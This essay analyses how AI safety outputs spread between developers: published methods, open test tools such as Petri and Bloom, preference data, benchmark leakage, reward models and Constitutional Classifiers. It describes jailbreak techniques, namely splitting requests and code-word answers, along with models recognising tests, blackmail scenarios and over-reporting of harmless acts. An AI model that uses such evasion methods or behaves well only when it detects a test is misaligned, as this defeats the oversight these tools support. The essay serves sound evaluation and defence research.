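Papers are hardest to classify when they report a result but leave out what a reader would need to reproduce it. OpenAI's 2026 post on the Model Spec comes with a chart of how well successive models comply with the Spec, and OpenAI believes the chart mostly reflects real improvement. A rival can learn from it that such progress is possible, but not how to achieve it.

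That can still be worth a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five plausible ways to get a certain improvement, that each costs $1 million to try, and that at most one of them works. Success would be worth $10 million to developer B, but B puts the chance that any of the five works at only 40%. If one does, B will need three attempts on average to find it. If none does, B will pay for all five and get nothing. B's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is

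0.4 × (10 − 3) − 0.6 × 5 = −0.2

so B doesn't start. Then developer A announces that one of the five works but won't say which. B now expects a profit of 10 − 3 = $7 million and starts at once. If A also names the one that works, B spends $1 million and makes $9 million.

Measured by the costs B avoids, the bare announcement has a spillover share of 0, because B still has to do the full search, which costs $3 million on average. Naming the right approach saves B $2 million of that, a spillover share of about 0.67. But the bare announcement does lead B to spend $3 million on a problem it was spending nothing on before, which is the opposite of free-riding. If the improvement makes models safer, this benefits everyone except perhaps A.

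The announcement changes B's decision in this example because B was undecided. B would have started anyway if it had put the chance of success above 42%. B also has to believe A, and has less reason to if nobody can reproduce the paper's results.

### The five questions for published ideas

1. Can a rival get it without consent? Yes, and legally, unless there is a patent. But the rival often gets only the idea and part of the recipe.

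2. What does copying or rebuilding cost? Copying the text costs nothing. Getting the same result can cost a great deal, as it did Meta, and depends on the data, the computing and the skill of the team.

3. How long does the lead last? For the idea itself, it ends on the day of publication. Meta reported using human feedback 16 months after the InstructGPT paper, and DeepSeek reported using Constitutional AI after two years, but either may have started well before it said so. Developers were still using both methods long after that, so rivals had plenty of time to benefit.

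4. Does wider use lower its worth? Usually not, and it may raise it, since other people find the mistakes. Some defences against deliberate attacks are an exception, because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, attackers can read the paper too.

5. Does it work on another developer's model? Training methods generally do: learning from human feedback went from a simulated robot to GPT-3 and then to Llama 2. Interpretability findings are less certain to carry over. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, remarks that outsiders have no idea whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models whose designs are secret, though at least some of the work probably transfers. The developers of those models can find out for themselves, at no charge.

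## Open tools, datasets and tests

Readers of a published paper still have to write the code and collect the data, unless the researchers release these too. An open safety tool is software that automates part of alignment research, such as running a model through hundreds of test conversations and scoring the results. Some developers also release trained classifiers.

The code of an open tool is a public good, like a published method, but someone has to pay for its upkeep. Programmers have to fix bugs and adapt the tool to each new model, and they can't spend those hours on other work. Since the updated version is free to everyone, each user has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the work.

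### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for automated alignment tests. Testers had mostly built simulated environments and read the transcripts by hand. With Petri, language models do most of this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of what to test, such as whether a model will blackmail someone to preserve its goals.
2. The auditor model plans an approach and sets the scene. It writes messages from a simulated user, invents tools for the model under test, and makes up the results that these tools return.
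3. The target model, the one under test, responds. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else.
4. The judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so that researchers can find the most worrying conversations quickly.

Anthropic tried the first version on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, but the comparison is uncertain because Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was in a test. The transcripts also showed unexpected behaviour that an average score would hide. Some models tried to report their fictional employer for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

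Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Anthropic also tried to make the tests harder to recognise, since a model that notices a test may behave better. It rewrote scenarios that felt artificial and added a classifier that checks the auditor's actions before the target model sees them and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. For Claude models, the median relative drop in how often they recognised a test was 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone, and 47.3% with both.

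Anthropic had hidden the temptations more carefully to make the scenarios more realistic, and some models missed them as a result. Several models took less unprompted initiative in the new version, which may reflect the scenarios more than the models.

In May 2026, Anthropic transferred development of Petri, its AI test tool, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets users modify the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software that it has in real use.

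Anthropic said it transferred Petri to make it independent, because people across the industry are more likely to see its results as neutral and credible if no AI company controls it. This motive is believable, since a company that publishes a test on which its own model comes first will have trouble convincing competitors. Inventors of training methods lose their lead when rivals adopt them, whereas a test's scores become more meaningful for everyone who reports them when rivals accept the test.

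Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran Petri with OpenAI models as auditor, judge and target, using 1,500 audits for each of several ways of editing training data. Petri therefore works without any Anthropic model, but these uses don't show how much Anthropic's competitors rely on it to test their own products.

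### Inspect

AISI's own open tool, Inspect, is more general than Petri. It is a framework for writing and running many kinds of tests, and Petri runs on it, as *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes. The documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, describes three parts. A dataset holds questions and their target answers. A solver gets a response from the model, either by just asking or by having it reason and criticise its own answer first. A scorer compares the response with the target answer. In one example, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, the question is where she will look for it, and the scorer checks for "pantry".

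UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024, and more than 240 people have since contributed code, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing "features which would take us ...". The spillover share is close to 1 for a user like Apollo, which gets the complete tool without paying for its development.

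British taxpayers paid for much of that work. Some users also contribute improvements to the shared code, including METR, another evaluation organisation, which built its own platform on top of Inspect. Contributing can be in a user's own interest, because a user that keeps a fix to itself may have to redo it whenever the shared version changes.

### Who pays for upkeep

Inspect's companion library, Inspect Evals, offers ready-made versions of published tests. It had more than 90 in September 2025 and now has over 200. Its users include AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND.

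In autumn 2025 the library's maintainers at Arcadia Impact appealed for $50,000. They had asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, but got a three-month contract for £53,000, which covered 1.2. Two grantmakers, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, gave $10,000 and $20,000 respectively, and both thought a larger funder should take over. Government testers called the library central to their work, yet its maintainers had to ask for donations that would be tiny sums for a large AI developer.

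Working code still needs upkeep. The tests in the library depend on other people's software, and Arcadia Impact warned that an update to that software can stop a test from running. Worse, the test may keep running but give different results without anybody noticing. Petri needs upkeep too. According to Meridian Labs' release notes for version 3.0, some Google and xAI models rejected the format in which Petri described its invented tools, so the maintainers had to change it.

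By November 2026 Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, had taken over the inspect-evals library. Its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) is still free to download, but the maintainers now accept code only from people they have approved in advance. Anyone else can report a problem and upload records that demonstrate it. The rule probably exists because reviewing strangers' code takes up the maintainers' time and attention, which are rival.

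### Preference data

In 2022 Anthropic released HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), a dataset of the human comparisons that developers use for training on human feedback. Each of its more than 160,000 records contains two versions of a conversation and marks the one that a person judged more helpful or less harmful. Any developer can use the records to train a reward model without making them less useful to others.

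Meta used free preference datasets, alongside its own much larger collection, to train the reward models for Llama 2. It kept collecting data as Llama 2 improved, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the answers it scores stop resembling those it learned from. Free preference data therefore saves a rival part of the cost of collecting its own, but it saves less as the answers from the rival's models become less like those in the data.

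Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, argued that developers have an incentive to free-ride on what they called safety-enhancing data, such as comparisons that make a model less harmful, because everyone benefits from safer AI systems whether or not they paid. The data is often extremely expensive to produce, and a developer that takes the time to collect it may lose customers to one that doesn't. They proposed a public trust that would pay for such data and publish it.

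The argument conflates the data with the lower risk it brings. Rivals benefit from the lower risk even if the developer keeps the data secret, but they can use the data for free only if it is published. The commercial part of the argument is also uncertain, as Chan and colleagues admitted, because it depends on how much customers care about safety. The case for public funding is weaker for data like Anthropic's, which also makes a model more helpful, than for data that doesn't improve the product.

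### How published tests lose their worth

Developers can run a public test as often as they like without wearing it out. The damage comes from training on the questions.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024, and developers widely reported their models' scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores. It had used one model to test whether three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or the original programmers' solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a problem's description and solution, including the line numbers, from the problem's identification number alone.

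This could happen without any company cheating, because the problems came from public software projects, which AI developers commonly use as training data. The test also had faults besides leaked answers. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including checks that rejected correct solutions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage in four open base models, meaning models that haven't yet been post-trained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with correct answers, that weren't in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions of one coding test in order and reproduced a typo, "examble".

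The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it along with its answer. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 tests, giving no credit for leaked questions:

| Base model | Share of the coding test HumanEval that leaked | Average score | Score without leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
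| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

After the correction for leaked questions, ERNIE fell from first place to last. The correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but a buyer who saw only the original scores could not have known how much the leaked questions had helped. The figures for DeepSeek and Hy3 suggest that developers can keep most test questions out of their training data. A developer that does this gets a lower score than one that doesn't, so it has little commercial reason to make the effort.

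These tests measure ability. A leaked alignment test can fail in another way, because a model may learn to recognise the test and behave well only there. But models can also recognise a test that has never leaked. Petri 2.0 addressed giveaways such as implausible users and obvious traps, which would have been a problem even if only Anthropic had used Petri. Only the damage from training on public scenarios makes a test a rival good.

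### One test with 1, 10 or 1,000 holders

Suppose that a test measures how often a model deceives its users. Each developer that holds a copy has a 1% chance per year of letting the questions slip onto the public web, perhaps by quoting them in a paper. Once that happens, every developer's next model learns them. The test is worth 1 unit to each holder if it lasts the year and nothing if it leaks. With n holders whose leaks are independent, the total expected value is

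V(n) = n × 0.99ⁿ

With one holder, the test has a 99% chance of lasting the year, and V is 0.99. With 10 holders, the chance falls to about 90%, but V rises to 9.0 because more developers benefit. The total, V, peaks at 36.6 with about 100 holders. With 1,000 holders, the chance is about 0.004% and V is 0.04, so all 1,000 developers together get less from the test than one would alone.

These invented numbers don't include the effect of deliberate cheating. A developer that is the only holder of a test has no reason to train on it, since it would only mislead itself. If 1,000 developers hold the test, one that trains on it gets all the benefit of its higher score, while everyone shares the loss of a trustworthy test. An open test therefore resembles a common-pool good, such as a fishery that can be overfished. It becomes a club good if the number of holders is limited, as when firms share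 a test only among themselves.

### Held-back and disposable tests

The usual solution is to keep some or all of the questions private. OpenAI now recommends tests that experts write privately, an approach it calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. For tests published online, it suggests passwords and canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Chan and colleagues had suggested that their proposed public trust could keep important tests of truthfulness and power-seeking out of the data it supplied.

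Keeping a test secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the questions for flaws, and they have to trust whoever reports the scores. Running the test on a company's online model also sends the questions to that company's computers, so the test stays secret only if the company doesn't keep the questions or train on them.

Another approach is to publish a tool that writes new questions and to treat the questions as disposable. Anthropic released one in December 2025, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe as a complement to Petri. Petri explores many kinds of behaviour, while Bloom measures how often one particular kind occurs. It works in four stages:

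1. A model studies a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It runs them, playing the user and simulating the tools.
4. A judge model scores the transcripts, and another summarises the whole set.

Bloom normally produces different scenarios on each run, so a model can't pass by memorising an old set. Gupta and colleagues tested it on ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair instructed to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished the two models in nine pairs. In the tenth, the ordinary model showed the odd behaviour about as often as the instructed one.

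Scores on new questions are harder to compare than scores on fixed ones, however, because they depend on which model runs the scenarios. One odd behaviour produced a difference of about six points on Bloom's ten-point scale with most models in that role, but only one point with GPT-5. The researchers therefore ask anyone who reports a Bloom score to publish the settings too. A developer could still use those settings to generate scenarios and train its model on them, but it couldn't pick the scenarios up by accident from the web.

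### The five questions for tools, training data and tests

| | Tools | Training data | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival get it without consent? | Once it is open, anyone can download it legally. | The same holds for published data. Getting private data takes theft or a leak. | Anyone can read a public test. A held-back one can leak, including to a company whose model it measures. |
| What does copying or rebuilding cost? | Copying costs nothing. Rebuilding Inspect's features would have taken Apollo months. Upkeep costs money every year. | Copying costs nothing. Rebuilding means paying people for new comparisons. | Copying costs nothing. Experts' questions are expensive, but Anthropic needed only a few days to make four sets with Bloom. |
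| How long does the lead last? | It ends on release. | It ends on release, and the data becomes less useful as models change. | A held-back test gives its owner an advantage until it leaks. |
| Does wider use lower its worth? | No. Users find bugs and add features, though they also take up the maintainers' time. | No. | Yes, if the questions reach training data. |
| Does it work on another developer's model? | Yes, with adjustments like those Petri needed for Google's and xAI's models. | Partly. It works best for models whose answers resemble those in the data. | Yes, and much of its value lies in comparing different developers' models. |

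## Trained reward models and safety classifiers

A developer can publish its method, and even some of its data, and still keep the resulting models to itself. In alignment work, these are mainly reward models and safety classifiers. Each is a file of numbers that the developer can keep on its own computers, so excluding rivals is easy. A rival that does get the file may find it of little use, because it fits another company's model and rules.

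### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns one number, the score r. It learns from pairs of answers to the same request, A and B, with a record of which one a person preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formula for turning two scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

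If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1.5), or about 82%. Training moves the scores towards the person's choice in proportion to the error. If the person chose A, the error is 0.18 and the gap widens a little. If the person chose B, the error is 0.82, and the push in the other direction is about four and a half times as strong. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result, and a 2.0 from one company's reward model can't be compared with a 2.0 from another's.

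Computing is probably a small part of the cost of training a reward model, because developers start from a language model they already have and usually go through the data only once or twice. The comparisons cost more, as Meta found when it collected over a million of them, and telling good ones from bad ones takes skill. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way to reduce human labour. People and AI models first judge comparisons together over several rounds, and then reward models check a much larger set for consistency without human help.

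### Open reward models

Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 requests. For most requests, the model had to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. An open Skywork model with 8 billion parameters averaged 84.1, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. On the safety questions, the Skywork model scored 96.7, compared with 88.1 for Gemini and 89.5 for Claude.

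This doesn't show that open reward models are better than private ones, because Gemini and Claude are general models asked to act as judges. Google and Anthropic don't release the reward models they use in training, so outsiders can't test them.

Developers of open reward models also borrow heavily from one another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the 20 best models on the first version of RewardBench shared a base model or were trained on very similar data. It also found that progress in open preference data had stalled since September 2024.

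### Constitutional Classifiers

A safety classifier runs alongside a deployed model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system from Anthropic in which an input classifier checks the user's message and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and stops it midway if the full text looks likely to be harmful.

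The system is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or formatting a request so that a model answers it when it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field, such as chemical weapons, and so makes a safe model unsafe.

To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry (permitted) and purifying restricted chemicals (forbidden). A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained versions of Claude to tell permitted content from forbidden content.

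In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The researchers then built a more practical version, with classifiers made from a smaller Claude model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. After five days, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak.

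Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or get the model to answer in code words, which looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. The researchers switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges.

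In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model has to compute those activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (input and output classifiers = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
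|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's computing overhead at roughly 1%, which is a large saving. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure in the third column is based on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the row above, the testers would have found one or two. Anthropic also contrasts the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but a system of the old design refused only 0.073% in this comparison, so most of the drop may have come from retuning the old design.

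### What Anthropic published and what it kept

Anthropic published most of the method. The 2025 paper includes the constitution on chemical weapons and the instructions given to the classifiers. The 2026 paper gives the formulas for training the probe and the weights (0.55 and 0.45) that the final system applies to the probe and classifier scores, respectively. Sharma and colleagues left out some details "to preserve system security".

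Anthropic kept the trained classifiers and the training data to itself. Several of the classifiers are modified versions of Claude Haiku, a model Anthropic sells, so releasing them would also have given away much of Haiku.

Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. In tests, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous queries with no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic runs the classifier on Claude and said it would share the approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Those developers would still need the NNSA's list of warning signs, which came out of a year of tests. Few AI companies employ people who could write such a list.

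### Open classifiers

Other developers have released trained classifiers for anyone to download. Meta's Llama Guard is one of the best known, and Alibaba later released Qwen3Guard. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) provides a classifier that covers 119 languages, along with the software to run it on a company's own machines.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that lets anyone use, change and deploy it. The user supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the model as an open version of an approach the company uses in a private tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI could release gpt-oss-safeguard without giving away a product because the gpt-oss models it was built from were already free.

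OpenAI also compared the open classifier with its private one, Safety Reasoner, and such direct comparisons are rare. Both were more accurate than GPT-5 at applying several policies at once. The open classifier scored slightly higher than Safety Reasoner on a set of moderation examples from 2022, though not by a statistically significant margin, and slightly lower on ToxicChat, a public test made from messages to a chatbot. Rivals therefore seem to get nearly all of the private classifier's accuracy for free, at least for everyday moderation. For complex risks, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. Reasoning classifiers are also expensive to run. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning, and a rival using the open classifier would have to supply its own chips.

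Most other comparisons are indirect because they use general models in place of the classifiers that companies keep private. *UniGuard* (2026) compares open classifiers with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) compares classifiers for images with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Sharma and colleagues found that a general Claude model instructed to act as a classifier did worse than their dedicated classifiers. An open classifier could therefore beat every general model it is compared with and still be much worse than the classifiers the companies use.

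### Why a released model may not fit

Malik and colleagues tested reward models in two ways. In the first, an open language model, Tulu 3 8B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the best. Across 113 reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench 2 tended to pick better answers (a correlation of 0.87). A reward model trained by another developer is quite useful for choosing among answers.

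In training, by contrast, the reward model's starting point mattered. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu, whose average score on nine tasks was 54.1 beforehand. Decent reward models built from Tulu itself raised the average to about 60, but those built from a different starting point often didn't help at all, even if they had top scores on RewardBench 2. Some of these came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares Tulu's base model and differs only in post-training, so it is much more closely related to Tulu than two rival companies' models are to each other.

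A rival that could go from 54 to 60 with its own reward model, but stays at 54 with a borrowed one, has a spillover share (β) of 0 for training, even though it has the complete file. Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of the best reward model and apply it to their own model. The experiment used small models, and nobody has published the same experiment on the largest ones.

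A reward model also goes out of date as training changes the answers it scores, which is why Meta kept collecting comparisons for Llama 2. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gets better results by retraining the reward model at intervals during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes the reward model even more dependent on the model being trained by using that model's internal states as input. If developers adopt such methods, a reward model they release will be a version they have already replaced.

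Classifiers that read only text are easier to move to another model. Cunningham and colleagues compared one system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with another guarding Claude Opus 4, and thought the difference between the guarded models hardly mattered. A probe works only on the model it was trained for, because it has one weight for each of that model's internal activations, and another model has different activations, and a different number of them. A rival would have to train its own probe, though this takes little computing for anyone with labelled examples. Anthropic adopted the probe to save computing, but this also made its classifier system harder for others to use.

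*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained Llama Guard on a fixed list of harms, which had six categories at first and later 13. A company whose policy differs from that list gets wrong answers even when the classifier works perfectly. gpt-oss-safeguard largely avoids this problem because each user writes the policy.

The right policy also depends on what the guarded model can do. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because it feared that Fable 5 could help people make biological weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and cut these diversions by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A rival that had copied the launch version to guard a much weaker model would have frustrated biologists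 who used it, with little gain in safety.

### Secrecy as part of the defence

One argument for keeping a safety classifier secret is that secrecy helps it work, because people try to defeat classifiers in a way they don't with other alignment outputs. Someone who has a copy can test attacks in private, as often as they like, and use only the successful ones on the real product. Attacks made through a company's service leave records, so the company can investigate the account and retrain the classifier, but it can't retrain copies that other people have downloaded.

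The usual reply is that a defence should still work when attackers can inspect it. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Secrecy can also hide flaws from the defenders, and an attacker may find them anyway.

Both arguments have some force, and publishing the method while keeping the model private largely satisfies both. The trained weights are the closest thing a classifier has to a key, although replacing them takes far more work than changing a password. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to the people attacking the prototype, who still found no universal jailbreak, so keeping the design secret would probably have added little protection. The attackers never had the weights, so the test didn't measure how much keeping them secret contributed.

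Keeping safeguards secret can have drawbacks, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Anthropic had put safeguards on Fable 5 that limited its help with developing advanced language models, and users couldn't see when they took effect. After complaints, the company apologised and made them visible (Fortune, 2026). In a statement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false alarms for a while. Both the secrecy and the false alarms burden honest users.

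### A free classifier on someone else's computers

OpenAI also offers a moderation service. Developers send it text or images and get back scores for categories such as harassment and violence. The service is free, and almost anyone can open an account, so it looks like a public good.

OpenAI's free moderation service is still excludable, because the company can turn users away. When OpenAI introduced the service, it allowed customers to check only text that its own models had produced. The service also has rate limits. For images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI has a separate classifier that only approved organisations can use. Both run on OpenAI's computers, so the company controls who can use each one. The general service is therefore a club good, although OpenAI currently charges nothing for it and admits nearly everyone.

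Researchers relied for about a decade on Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit for detecting abusive comments. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will stop working after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) adds that researchers' dependence on the tool had already left them unable to compare results over time or explain its biases. In contrast, anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard can keep using the same version for as long as they have a computer to run it on.

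A free classifier service is worth less to a competing AI developer than a classifier it can download for free, because the developer would have to send its customers' messages to a rival and adjust its own thresholds whenever the rival updated the classifier. It could try to train a copy on the service's answers, but the rate limits would slow it down.

### The five questions for reward models and classifiers

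1. Can a rival get it without consent? It can't get a private file except by theft or a leak. It can legally rebuild the model from a published method. Once a developer has released the file, nobody can take it back.

2. What does copying or rebuilding cost? Copying the file costs nothing. Rebuilding a reward model means collecting comparisons. Rebuilding a classifier takes a capable model, a well-written policy and people to attack the result. Anthropic paid out $150,000 to participants in its two contests in total, which is little for a large developer, but the researchers' time surely cost far more.

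3. How long does the lead last? It lasts until a rival builds an equivalent, and that may be long enough. Anthropic published a new classifier design within a year of the first, and a reward model can go stale during a single training run.

4. Does wider use lower its worth? For a reward model, no. For a classifier it can, because attackers can study an open one, and an attack that gets past it may work on every product that uses it.

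5. Does it work on another developer's model? A reward model can sort another model's answers but often fails to train it. A classifier that reads text works on almost any language model if the policy suits the new owner. A probe works only on the model it was made for.

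## The unwritten know-how of safety teams

A company's rivals can read its papers, download its tools and still fail to train a model as well as it does, because some of what its staff know isn't in any document. The chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, quotes his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The term covers skills such as riding a bicycle, but also facts that nobody has written down, such as which training runs failed. A company could write down a list of those runs, and a rival could then steal it.

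### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The laser was fairly small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

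In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, by asking at each one for the names of others. A questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country found no more. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had taught them. The TEA laser suited the study because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked.

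Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the 12 main transfers, somebody moved for a longer period. Two attempts to learn from a person who knew all the particulars, but had never built the laser, failed.

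In a much later interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that the articles had left out one detail, which was that the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. A circuit diagram shows that the two are connected but not how far apart they are, so people who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up.

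Some of the gaps were deliberate. Scientists who felt they were competing answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, which one described as telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Outsiders can therefore mistake secrecy for tacit knowledge.

Collins acknowledged that a new field with visible apparatus illustrated the argument unusually well, and that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. This nearly happened, as one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Tacit knowledge made the laser hard to copy but didn't stop other competent teams from developing their own.

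### Nuclear weapons

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the historical record and designers' recollections to argue something similar about a much larger project. It concludes that if all design work stopped and the designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense.

In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, with a sketch and measurements. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research. Missing skills can't explain the whole delay, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer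 than the United States, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

A comparison within the United States avoids some of these problems. When the government founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of the first, Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, and one was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. But the Livermore designers were also trying new designs and materials, which could have failed even with experienced designers.

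Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. Know-how probably works the same way in AI, giving its owner lead time and raising the cost of imitation.

### Natural excludability

Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer developed the idea of natural excludability in a 1998 paper on American biotechnology. A discovery is naturally excludable if others can use it only after working alongside someone who has mastered it. The discoverer can explain it fully in public, without a patent, and still have few imitators.

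To test the idea, they identified "star" scientists, who had made more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or published at least 20 articles reporting them. Firms tended to enter biotechnology where and when these stars were actively publishing, even after the researchers accounted for nearby universities and research funding. In *Growing by Leaps and Inches* (2002), Darby and Zucker extended the argument to other breakthrough technologies, including lasers and semiconductors, and called the way such knowledge spreads "learning-by-doing-with".

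Natural excludability declines as people build equipment that replaces skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to operate it.

### What is tacit in alignment work

Much of the skill in post-training lies in choosing and cleaning data. A developer combines many datasets, and leaving one out or mixing it in badly may harm the model without triggering an error message. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had been too willing to follow harmful instructions from the businesses deploying them. It traced the problem partly to a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. Someone who has dealt with such a mistake knows what to check first when a later model misbehaves.

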